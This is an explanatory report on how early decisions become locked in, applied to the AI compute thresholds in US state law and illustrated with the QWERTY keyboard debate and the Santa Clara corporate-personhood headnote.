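# How early decisions in AI governance become locked in, and how they can be revisited

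## What it means for an early decision to be locked in

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) gave 10^26 arithmetic operations as an example of the amount of computing above which a new AI model might be dangerous, but said they had no definite recommendation. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California, New York and Illinois now have that figure in their laws.

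Most of the rules governing AI are only a few years old, and some began when someone who needed a number, a definition or a test took one that was at hand, and others copied it. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied the same pattern in railways, typewriters and court decisions, and they disagree about how often it does harm.

### Training computation and frontier models

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of calculations over data. One calculation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOPs measures the computation, or "compute", used in training. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares this total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. 10^26 FLOPs is a hundred trillion trillion operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

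A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Lawmakers who want to regulate such models need a test that a company can apply before it has built one, and several legislatures have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the reasons: capability tends to rise with compute, developers can estimate compute in advance, and regulators can check it afterward. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk lawmakers want to control.

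### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier choices, or their order, as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Paul David, who made the idea famous, applied the term in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to economic changes in which events far in the past, some of them accidents, have an important influence on the outcome. The political scientist Paul Pierson objected in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that the broad version of the idea amounts to little more than "history matters". He keeps the term for processes in which each step down a path makes another more likely, because leaving the path keeps getting harder.

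Both of them illustrate the mechanism with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mix settles down, but nobody can predict where, and a second run will probably end with a different mix. Both colors survive in this simple version. David also describes a version in which the leading color's advantage grows without limit, and one color eventually takes over practically the whole urn.

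That second urn comes closer to lock-in, which is a narrower idea than path dependence. A choice is locked in when it persists because those able to change it won't bear the switching cost, even if an alternative would be better. The switching cost is whatever people must spend or give up to move from one rule, standard or practice to another. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states that unless the present value of the gain from a new technology exceeds the switching cost, each user does best to keep the old one as long as everyone else does, although all of them might be better off with a different one.

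Rules are also complicated because the people who would bear the burden of changing them are often not the people who would benefit. A legislature may leave alone a definition that slightly burdens each of a thousand companies, because reopening the statute would use up the legislature's own time and goodwill.

In this report, lock-in means that rules and practices have become hard to revise. Some writers on the long-term future use the same word for the permanent fixing of humanity's values, which is not the meaning used here.

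An unexamined decision is one that someone adopted without argument or evidence, or copied without repeating the doubts its author expressed. The 10^26 figure may be an example. Two years after Anderljung and colleagues declined to recommend it, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as having "emerged as a standard". An unexamined decision may still be good, and it may be easy to reverse. A rule that experts debated for years can still become locked in and outlast the reasons for it.

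### What keeps a rule in place

People often keep a standard because others use it. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favored a different one, because through traffic was cheaper and better on a common gauge. *Path Dependence*, a survey in economic history, gives this as a standard case. People also invest time in complying with a standard. A typist cannot recover the hours spent learning one keyboard, nor can a company recover the time spent building its record-keeping around one legal definition.

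David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended this reasoning from machines to organizations. An organization's communication codes and channels resemble durable equipment, and shared experience lets its members anticipate one another without direction. A new rule can make both less useful, which helps explain why even small changes in wording meet resistance.

Rules also refer to one another. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a frontier model, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Changing the compute figure that defines a frontier model would therefore change who must comply with every duty that uses those definitions.

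Groups that benefit from an early decision can also help lock it in. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that licensing AI developers could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licenses. Those companies would have little reason to campaign for easier entry.

Finally, changing a rule usually needs more agreement than keeping it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, opponents have more stages at which they can block legislation than agency rulemaking. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update its compute threshold, but changing its $100 million cost threshold would have required a new statute. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes OpenAI's June 2026 suggestion that Congress write the recent state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, barring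 them from making their own. A revision that one state legislature can now make by itself would then need an act of Congress.

Pierson considers politics especially prone to path dependence because political action is mostly collective, formal institutions resist change, those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, drew on Pierson's work to argue that governments find new institutions, including AI agencies, difficult to change once they exist, so early decisions about their form can constrain later policy or speed it up.

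Some of this resistance is deliberate and useful. A statute is hard to pass, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the effort gives it democratic legitimacy and better protection against legal challenge than a regulation has. Companies can hardly plan around a threshold that changes every few months.

Court decisions persist because later courts follow them or give them weight as precedent. A judge who faces a question that another court has already answered will usually start from that answer. If the earlier court stands above the judge's own, the judge must generally follow it. Otherwise, the judge is free to disagree but may find it easier to adopt the existing reasoning than to work through the problem again. People then arrange their contracts and businesses around the result, which gives the next court a reason to keep it.

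### Three degrees of path dependence

None of this shows that anyone made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists were conflating three different claims, and that evidence for the two weaker ones was making the strongest seem more plausible than it should. They illustrate the difference with VHS and Betamax, the rival home-video formats of the 1970s.

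If VHS and Betamax had been equally good, the victory of either would have been arbitrary and lasting, but harmless. Liebowitz and Margolis call this first-degree path dependence. If Betamax had proved superior only after VHS had won, buyers would have had reason to regret their choice, even though it was sensible given what they knew at the time. This is second-degree path dependence.

Third-degree path dependence requires that a better and feasible alternative was available, that someone knew this or could have found out, and that people took the worse option anyway. It would fit the video case if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start, each unaware that the others did too. It would also fit if everyone knew today that a switch would bring more than it cost, and still nobody moved. (Liebowitz and Margolis go on to argue that the real VHS won on merit, because its larger cassette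 could record for longer.)

In the harmless case, no alternative to the actual option would have brought society benefits greater than its costs, both discounted to the time of the choice. In the regrettable case, at least one alternative would have, but people learn this only later. In the third-degree case, at least one would have, and the information was available when they chose. Only this last case contains an avoidable mistake, since people who could not have known of a better option did nothing wrong by passing it over.

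Switching costs count when deciding whether to change a rule now. If a better rule exists but the costs of switching to it exceed the benefits, Liebowitz and Margolis consider keeping the existing rule the right decision. A rule can therefore be locked in and widely regretted without being inefficient in their sense.

They also think the third degree is rare in markets, because a person who knows of a better option can usually profit from it. The owner of a superior technology can subsidize its first users and recover the money from later ones. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) rejected the scheme as of limited use to historians and misleading for economic policy.

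It seems worth keeping for the study of rules because it directs attention to the right evidence: a warning on the record, an alternative that someone had already proposed, and an official with the power to adopt it. But the reassurance about markets applies poorly to rules, because nobody owns a better legal definition or can recover the cost of persuading the first legislatures to use it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

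Second-degree regret is likely with any new technology, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the early stages, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

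The same difficulty applies to rules for a technology. A rule is easiest to change when it is new, before companies have adapted to it and other lawmakers have copied it, but that is also when people have the least experience of how it works. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that AI's future capabilities were very hard to predict and that governments had to balance early preparation against waiting for better information. They concluded that uncertainty should not delay action, and called for regular review of the resulting safety standards.

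Collingridge proposed several remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of his argument. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, making a system less sensitive to error, managing how entrenched a technology becomes, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Much of this amounts to preferring decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. That standard is hard for a law to meet, because the features that make a law dependable also make it slow to correct.

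### Four questions to ask of an early rule

Four questions help to distinguish harmless conventions, understandable errors and avoidable errors, whether the case is a keyboard layout or a compute threshold.

Drafts, committee reports and court opinions can show whether anyone argued about a decision when it was adopted, and whether the people who made it weighed alternatives. If they ignored a warning they had in front of them, that suggests the mistake was avoidable. If nobody at the time had the relevant knowledge, it is fairer to call it bad luck.

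A later adopter of a rule may have checked it and agreed with it, or may simply have wanted the same rule as everyone else. According to Maldonado, New York replaced parts of its own definition with California's language in March 2026. In July, the Illinois governor signed a law modeled on those of California and New York, which Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Where legislators want uniformity for its own sake, adoption by three states does not show that each independently judged the definition to be sound.

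How firmly an early decision is locked in depends less on the total burden of changing it than on who bears that burden. Even a modest burden can block a change if it falls on the only body able to make the change, while a large one may not if the people who bear it have no say.

Whether a decision is locked in depends on who can change it, and the evidence depends on whether anyone has tried. A rule that nobody has challenged may be locked in, or it may suit everyone well enough. Attempts to revise a rule, including failed ones, are better evidence because they show who objected and what they stood to lose.

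## The QWERTY keyboard and the contest between technical standards

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row, is the best-known example of an early choice that lasted. Inventors in the United States and Britain patented seven improved layouts between 1909 and 1924, and August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented another in the 1930s. None replaced QWERTY, and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether typists lost anything as a result.

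### How typists came to share one layout

David begins his account in 1867, when Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and two friends applied for a patent on a writing machine. Each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam. The typist could not see the printing point, so a jammed bar kept printing the same letter until someone lifted the carriage to look. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes, including moving the R into the top row. A salesman could then impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

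The layout suited the early machine well. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a test that counted how often two letters with neighboring bars came up together in a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. They also quote a letter of November 1872 in which Sholes's partner, James Densmore, described having to unlearn the previous arrangement and added that "it is better to have them all alike".

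The reason for the layout soon weakened. By the 1890s manufacturers were selling machines that printed where the typist could see, and others that had no bars to jam. Some of the machines without bars used the Ideal layout, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where a typist's fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words. QWERTY's lead was also small. David estimates that the country had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without bars began offering QWERTY too.

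David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists developed on the Remington in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and people learning to type wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Each new QWERTY machine therefore made QWERTY training a little more valuable, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines a little more valuable. As the layout spread, it became cheaper to use than its rivals.

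Typists also could not easily undo their training. An employer had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Meanwhile, rearranging the keys was getting cheaper for manufacturers. So manufacturers adapted to the typists, without anyone having designed the system as a whole.

David argued that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came mainly from Dvorak's supporters, who had long held most of the world's speed records, and from US Navy experiments in the 1940s. According to the Navy, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost within ten days of returning to full-time work.

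### Why a small lead can decide the outcome

David drew on the work of Brian Arthur, a fellow economist at Stanford. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best one. Arthur had set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

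Two options, A and B, compete for users. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose an option and keep it. Half of them lean toward A and gain 10 + 0.1n from A and 8 + 0.1n from B, where n is the number of people already using that option. The other half lean toward B and gain 8 + 0.1n from A and 10 + 0.1n from B.

At first everyone follows their own taste. Suppose A then pulls ahead by chance. For people who lean toward B, taste gives B an extra 2 points, while A gains 0.1 points for each user by which it leads. A lead of 20 cancels their preference exactly, and we can assume they still choose B when the two are worth the same to them. Once A leads by 21, it is worth 0.1 points more than B even to them, so everyone chooses A from then on.

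Until that point, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. If the lead is now d, its square after the next arrival will be either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by an average of one per arrival. It starts at zero and must reach 21², or 441, before the market locks in, so lock-in takes 441 arrivals on average. A single run can be much shorter or longer.

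If the benefit of each existing user doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a lead of 10 is enough to offset a newcomer's taste for the other option, and a lead of 11 decides the winner. The expected number of arrivals before that happens falls to 11², or 121. Early luck also matters more. An option that leads by seven wins about four times in five, compared with two times in three when the benefit is 0.1.

In this example neither option is better overall, so it hardly matters which one wins. But Arthur pointed out that the worse option can win if the two improve at different rates. Suppose that everyone has the same tastes, and gains 10 + 0.1n from A and 8 + 0.2n from B, where n is the number of people who have already chosen that option. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 8, and each later arrival has a stronger reason to do the same. Someone who arrives after 100 others gains 20, but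 would have gained 28 if everyone had chosen B. Yet anyone who chooses B alone gets only 8.

The model also shows why the timing of a correction matters. In the original example, when A leads by 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade the next person who leans toward B to choose it. After another hundred people choose A, its lead is 121 and the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect on a market that has locked in.

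These results depend on strong assumptions. Nobody in the model can wait, look ahead or change their mind, and nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win early users. If the benefits of having more users eventually level off, the two technologies can share the market. So the model proves only that lock-in to a worse technology is possible. Determining whether it happened with typewriters requires evidence about typing.

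### The evidence for Dvorak's layout

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis retold the story for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), which describes their search for the Navy study. Neither the Navy's library nor the National Archives could produce it. They finally found a copy at Dvorak International, based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, and suspected that the scholars who cited the study had been relying on one another. Arthur's working paper, for instance, had called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for touch typing and passed on a report that Dvorak's layout was 35 percent faster.

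In the study, 14 Navy typists retrained on Dvorak's layout for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words per minute, took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent.

The comparison was unfair. The report does not explain how the Navy chose the typists in either group. The investigators compared each Dvorak typist's first test with the last, but for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some of the improvement as starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also found a statement by Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself. Dvorak was then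 the Navy's leading expert on time and motion and owned the patent.

In 1956, Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, which was considering new typewriters for the federal government. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the agency decided to stay with QWERTY only a few months after announcing the experiment.

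Strong's trial had much better controls than the Navy's, though it had only ten typists per group. Strong tested whether people who already knew QWERTY should switch, which is a narrower question than the one David had raised. A theory of lock-in predicts that these typists often should not switch. The trial is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Liebowitz and Margolis do argue that Strong's results imply a higher eventual speed on QWERTY, but they concede that Strong did not emphasize this.

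Later tests found small differences. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak's layout after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists reached at most 97.6 percent of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout. Neither study gave a comparison group the same amount of extra practice on QWERTY. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found a 4.0 percent advantage for Dvorak's.

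Typing pairs of letters differs from ordinary typing, but if the 4 percent gain carried over, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,500 hours of typing to recover the time, far longer than ten days. An employer who expected the typist to leave within a year or two would have no reason to pay for the retraining.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the idea that QWERTY won by luck. Typing contests were common, and various machines did well in them, but popular histories give great weight to one held in Cincinnati in 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, won it on a Remington. Early in 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. McGurrin had won a New York contest the previous August at 95.8 words per minute. Converting a typewriter to a new layout was also inexpensive, at $5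 in the 1930s. Computer users can now switch layouts in software, but few do.

David's claim that the industry standardized on the wrong system therefore has little support, because it requires a large loss that nobody has shown. His account of why the layout persisted is more convincing. Typists, employers and manufacturers each had good reason to choose what the others had chosen, and a rival that was 4 percent faster could hardly have persuaded them to switch. In the terms that Liebowitz and Margolis later proposed, QWERTY looks like a harmless or mildly regrettable outcome, and probably not an avoidable mistake.

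Galbraith and Kay want to remove QWERTY from the debate on path dependence altogether because its inventors designed it deliberately and well. That doesn't seem to follow. Sholes had a good reason for his layout, but that reason disappeared within about 25 years and the layout is still in use.

### When everyone would gain by moving together

A standard can also survive when all of its users would be better off with another one. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that this depends on what the users know about each other. If firms have identical preferences and complete information, they all switch to the better standard. The last firm will follow once the rest have moved, the firm before it can count on that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can move safely. When firms are unsure what the others want, they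 may all keep the old standard, an outcome Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

Suppose two firms would each gain 2 if both adopted a new standard. A firm that moved alone would lose 5, and if neither moved, nothing would change. Each firm would follow if the other moved, but it will move first only if it thinks the chance of being followed is greater than five in seven, or about 71 percent. If each puts the chance at one half, it expects to lose an average of 1.5 by moving first, so neither moves and both miss the gain of 2.

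The obvious remedy is for the firms to talk to each other, and Farrell and Saloner discuss how far this helps. Talking should help most when the firms want the same thing. A firm that dislikes the new standard has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

In a second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they considered users who can only switch gradually. Those who switch first bear most of the burden of incompatibility, which again favors the old standard. But a new standard can also win too easily, because once enough users have switched, the rest are left on a standard that nobody else supports. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum.

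State legislatures could face both problems. The first state to amend a definition it shares with other states would leave companies working with two definitions until the others followed. But if that state were large enough, the others might follow even if the amendment was not an improvement.

### A laboratory test

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) noticed that textbooks kept using the same one or two examples of a worse product winning, and tested in a laboratory whether people really get stuck with the worse option. Eighty participants played in groups of four, with two people of each of two types, comparable to buyers and sellers. They earned more by meeting people of the other type on the same trading platform. Each run lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods, and everyone chose a platform freely in each of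 the remaining ten.

Moving alone reduced a person's payoff. In one version, each person earned 9 points per period, after fees, if all four met on the better platform, and 7 if all four met on the worse one. If one person left the worse platform while the others stayed, that person earned only 1.

In sixty runs, no group got stuck on the worse platform. Even when the better platform opened late and cost more to join, it had 90 percent of the market after four periods, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the theory of lock-in "probably should be laid to rest", with a possible exception for languages, because switching between them is difficult.

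That exception matters because the experiment left out most of what makes switching difficult. Participants had no skills to relearn, knew what each platform would pay, and could move again in the next period. Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger, objected that the payoffs did not fit technologies that improve with use or attract complementary products. He expected payoffs closer to Arthur's to produce lock-in quickly.

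Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and got the same result with the original payoffs. They then raised the reward for being the only person of one's type on the worse platform when both people of the other type are there, like a seller with two buyers and no competitor. The increase did not change anyone's best choice, whatever the others did, so in theory it should have made no difference, but cooperation collapsed. In one version, the better platform's share stayed below 30 percent for the last ten periods.

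Even so, these groups did not settle on the worse platform. In the final run, participants changed platforms 27 percent of the time from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say that this was not a QWERTY outcome. They found, however, that a head start for the worse platform reduced the probability of choosing the better one by roughly 10 percentage points, although the effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

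The two experiments are good evidence that a head start alone does not trap a small group of people who can see which option is better and can switch easily. If a bad rule persists under those conditions, someone probably benefits from it. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about laws in general. A group in the laboratory can try both platforms within minutes, while a legislature may return to a statute once in several years and has no table of payoffs showing which definition works better. The participants also received the payoffs from their own choices, whereas lawmakers mostly choose for other people. Companies that have built their procedures around a rule also do not start afresh each period.

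### The case for an early common standard

Waiting for the best standard can also do harm. Arthur describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but a mixture is dangerous, so agreeing early matters far more than studying the alternatives.

In the mid-nineteenth century, Europe's national telegraph networks had different systems and charges. At many borders, a clerk had to write out each incoming message and hand it to a colleague on the other side, who sent it on. In May 1865, twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention in Paris. It adopted Morse code for international traffic, set common rules for charges, and founded the body that is now the International Telecommunication Union. Waiting might have produced a better code than Morse, but clerks would have had to keep copying messages by hand in the meantime.

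*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI governance, where companies are unsure which of the many laws, standards and frameworks to follow. It lists early standards for definitions and measurement among the lessons of older industries. It also notes that a legislature that writes a new rule may improve on the existing ones but adds to the confusion, while one that copies a rule keeps things simple but entrenches that rule. On this view, three states had a respectable reason to use the same compute threshold even if none of them had studied the number, because a developer can then keep one set of records for all three.

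However, the argument is weaker for a compute threshold than for a telegraph code. Two operators who use different codes cannot communicate, whereas a company facing two thresholds can usually comply with both by following the lower one. The content of the choice also matters more than it did for Morse code, because a threshold determines which companies have legal duties.

The states that met in Paris also agreed to hold further conferences to revise the convention, and the next one took place in Vienna in 1868. Typists, employers and typewriter manufacturers never had a body that could call such a meeting.

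## The Santa Clara headnote and the constitutional rights of corporations

The US Supreme Court can change a shared legal rule for everyone by overruling its own decisions. Yet it has never fully explained why corporations count as "persons" with constitutional rights. Many lawyers trace that rule to a summary printed above an 1886 decision about railroad fences.

### A tax on railroads and their fences

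The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, requires each state to give every "person" under its authority the equal protection of its laws. Congress wrote it mainly to protect people freed from slavery. Railroad companies soon claimed its protection too, because several states were taxing and regulating them heavily.

California's constitution of 1879 let most property owners, but not railroads, subtract their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. According to *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act* (Harkins, 2014), the Southern Pacific had more than $43,000 of mortgage debt for each mile of track, and the state valued its line at about $15,000 a mile. Equal treatment would therefore have freed it from the tax.

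The railroad refused to pay, and the counties sued. Supreme Court justices then also sat as judges in lower federal courts, called circuit courts, and the cases went to Justice Stephen Field, a close friend of the railroad's owners. Field ruled for the railroad in *The Railroad Tax Cases* (1882) and again in *County of Santa Clara v. Southern Pacific* (1883). He reasoned that a corporation is a group of people who have joined to do business, and that its property is really theirs. In his view, people do not lose their protection against unfair taxes by forming a company, so a court must consider the rights of the company's members. The opinions in the two cases fill 89 pages.

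The first case, from San Mateo County, reached the Supreme Court in December 1882. Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had helped draft the amendment, told the justices that the drafters had changed "citizens" to "persons" at the last moment, and implied that they did so to include corporations. The drafters had made no such change. The Court left the case undecided for three years, dismissed it after the railroad paid the tax, and turned to Santa Clara County's claim for $13,366.53.

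Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote the Court's opinion of May 10, 1886, which the campaign group Reclaim Democracy! reproduces in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012). A state board could value a railroad's franchise, roadway, roadbed, rails and rolling stock, but only county officials could assess the fences along the line. The board had included the fences anyway, at $300 a mile. The record did not show whether it had counted fences on one side of the track or both, or along every mile. Harlan concluded that the county could not separate the lawful part of the tax from the unlawful part, so it could collect none of it. The railroad won, and the Court had "no occasion to consider the grave questions of constitutional law".

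Harkins regards the fences as an excuse. At $300 a mile, they made up only 2 percent of the assessed value, and the county had said in its brief that the Court could subtract them. But judges normally avoid a constitutional question when a narrower ground will settle the case, and Harlan said he left this one open for that reason.

### The remark and the headnote

Before the lawyers began their arguments in January 1886, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them that the Court did not wish to hear about whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does", he said. A judge's remark at a hearing is not a ruling, and this one might have gone unrecorded if J.C. Bancroft Davis, the reporter who prepared the Court's decisions for publication, had not recorded it.

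On May 26, sixteen days after the decision, Davis wrote to Waite to check that he had recorded the words correctly. Waite replied that the memorandum was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to mention the remark, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decisions".

Davis printed the remark just before the opinion. He also wrote a headnote, a summary that lawyers read to learn what a court has decided. The first headnote in the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific R. Co.* (1886) begins "The defendant Corporations are persons" and goes on to cite the equal protection clause. Yet on the next page Davis wrote that the Court had "passed by" the constitutional questions, so anyone who read on could see that the headnote was wrong.

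Waite's letter stayed among his private papers for many years, but Field objected publicly in a companion case decided the same day. He regretted that his colleagues had not settled the matter and warned that it would "continue to come, until it is authoritatively decided".

### How later judges cited the case

Harlan was among the first to treat the question as settled. Later in 1886, he dissented from a ruling against an insurance company in *Fire Association v. New York* and relied on Waite's remark to show that corporations were persons under the amendment. He gave the remark more weight than his own opinion in *Santa Clara* had allowed. The majority decided the case on another ground.

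The federal Circuit Court for the Northern District of Georgia took up the question in *Singer Manufacturing Co. v. Wright* (1887), in which the sewing-machine company challenged a state tax of $200 a year plus $10 for each of its agents. Judge Newman wrote that he had doubted for some time whether "person" included corporations, and that some courts had held that it did not. But he wrote that the point was "considered settled, I presume, by the language used by Chief Justice Waite". He gave no reasons of his own, and later in the opinion he noted that the Supreme Court had declined to decide the constitutional question. Singer still lost, because the state could tax different kinds of business differently. The headnote to Newman's opinion also states that a corporation is a "person", but omits the "I presume".

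Singer appealed, and Field wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Singer Manufacturing Company v. Wright* (1891). He began by explaining that the Court was "relieved from a consideration" of whether the tax discriminated.

In 1887, while sitting in a New Jersey circuit court, Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that *Santa Clara* had "expressly held" that corporations were entitled to equal protection. But in April 1888, he wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in another group of California tax cases, which he called "substantially similar" to *Santa Clara*, and according to Harkins, the Court again left the Fourteenth Amendment question undecided. In his summary of those cases, Davis described the questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)", contradicting the headnote he had written two years before.

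Meanwhile Field had begun to assert, in opinions for the whole Court, that the matter was closed. Harkins traces the statements through these cases:

| Case | What Field wrote about corporations | Support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| *Pembina Mining v. Pennsylvania* (March 1888) | "there is no doubt" that "person" includes them | A brief reason: they are associations of individuals |
| *Missouri Pacific v. Mackey* (April 1888) | "It is conceded" that they are persons | Citations of *Santa Clara* and *Pembina* |
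| *Minneapolis & St. Louis v. Beckwith* (January 1889) | "it was so held" in *Santa Clara* | Citations of *Santa Clara* and *Pembina* |
| *Home Insurance v. New York* (1890) | "It has been so decided by this court" | A citation of *Pembina* |
| *Charlotte, Columbia & Augusta v. Gibbes* (1892) | "so held in several cases by this court" | Citations of *Santa Clara*, *Pembina* and *Beckwith* |

Field gave a reason only in *Pembina*, where he repeated his 1882 argument in short form. A corporation lost each of the five cases, so none of the results depended on whether corporations are persons. Lawyers call a statement that doesn't affect the result dictum, and later courts need not follow it. But with each repetition, later courts had more Supreme Court opinions to cite. Justice David Brewer, Field's nephew, later listed *Minneapolis & St. Louis v. Herrick* among the authorities that had settled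 the question. *Herrick* doesn't discuss the question, because Field had decided it simply by referring to *Mackey*.

Harkins argues that Field misused the headnote knowingly, since he had complained in 1886 that the Court was leaving the question open. That complaint is hard to reconcile with *Beckwith*. The headnote made Waite's passing remark look like a ruling, but it may have mattered less than its reputation suggests, because much of this chain could have formed without it. Harkins reads Field's citation in *Mackey* as a reference to the headnote because it gives page 394, where the headnote appears. But the case also begins on that page, and lawyers ordinarily cite a case by its first page. Harlan and Newman both relied on Waite's remark, and in *Beckwith* Field cited the page on which Davis had printed it. A competing edition of the decision, from West Publishing, included the remark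 and left out the headnote.

At least one later court did look for reasons, which was unusual. In *Russell v. Croy* (1901), a Missouri court doubted that the Supreme Court had ever resolved the question. It went back to Field's circuit opinion, found its argument conclusive and adopted it. By contrast, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court cited *Santa Clara* in stating that the point had "been settled for almost a century". A modern reference entry, EBSCO's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Co.*, likewise describes the Court as having "announced" that corporations were persons.

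### Did the headnote change the law?

Some historians conclude that a point nobody had decided became law through a headnote, which is only a summary of the case. The record supports their view that *Santa Clara* did not decide the point. Waite, Harlan, Field and Bradley each wrote that it had not, the first three within weeks of the decision.

It does not follow that the law would have developed differently without Davis. Harkins suggests that Waite may only have been telling the lawyers to spend their time on other issues, since the Court had already heard days of argument about corporations. That explains why he cut the argument short. It does not explain why he added that all the justices agreed, or why he later confirmed a memorandum recording that they did. Harlan and Bradley were soon treating the point as settled, and no justice is known to have objected when Field said so for the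 Court. (Their silence is weaker evidence than it would be today, because justices then worked on one another's opinions much less closely.)

Older law also supported treating corporations as persons. The Supreme Court had counted them as persons under a peace treaty in 1823 and under a criminal statute in 1826. In 1871 Congress provided that "person" in later federal statutes could include them. In 1890, in a case about Minnesota's regulation of railroads, the Court found that a railroad had been denied equal protection and did not discuss whether it was a person. Even Harkins concedes that the outcome may have had "a certain inevitability."

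Not everyone agreed, however. The federal Circuit Court for the District of Louisiana had held in *Insurance Co. v. New Orleans* (1870) that a company was not a "person" under the amendment. Three years later, in the *Slaughter-House Cases*, the Supreme Court doubted that the equal protection clause would ever apply to anything except discrimination against Black people. DeMeola (2015) argues in *The Corporate Person* that earlier law had treated corporate personhood as an administrative tool that let a company own land or go to court, and that *Santa Clara* broke with that tradition. The county's lawyers had made a similar distinction in 1886, conceding that corporations were persons but denying that a company created by the state had the same protection as a human being.

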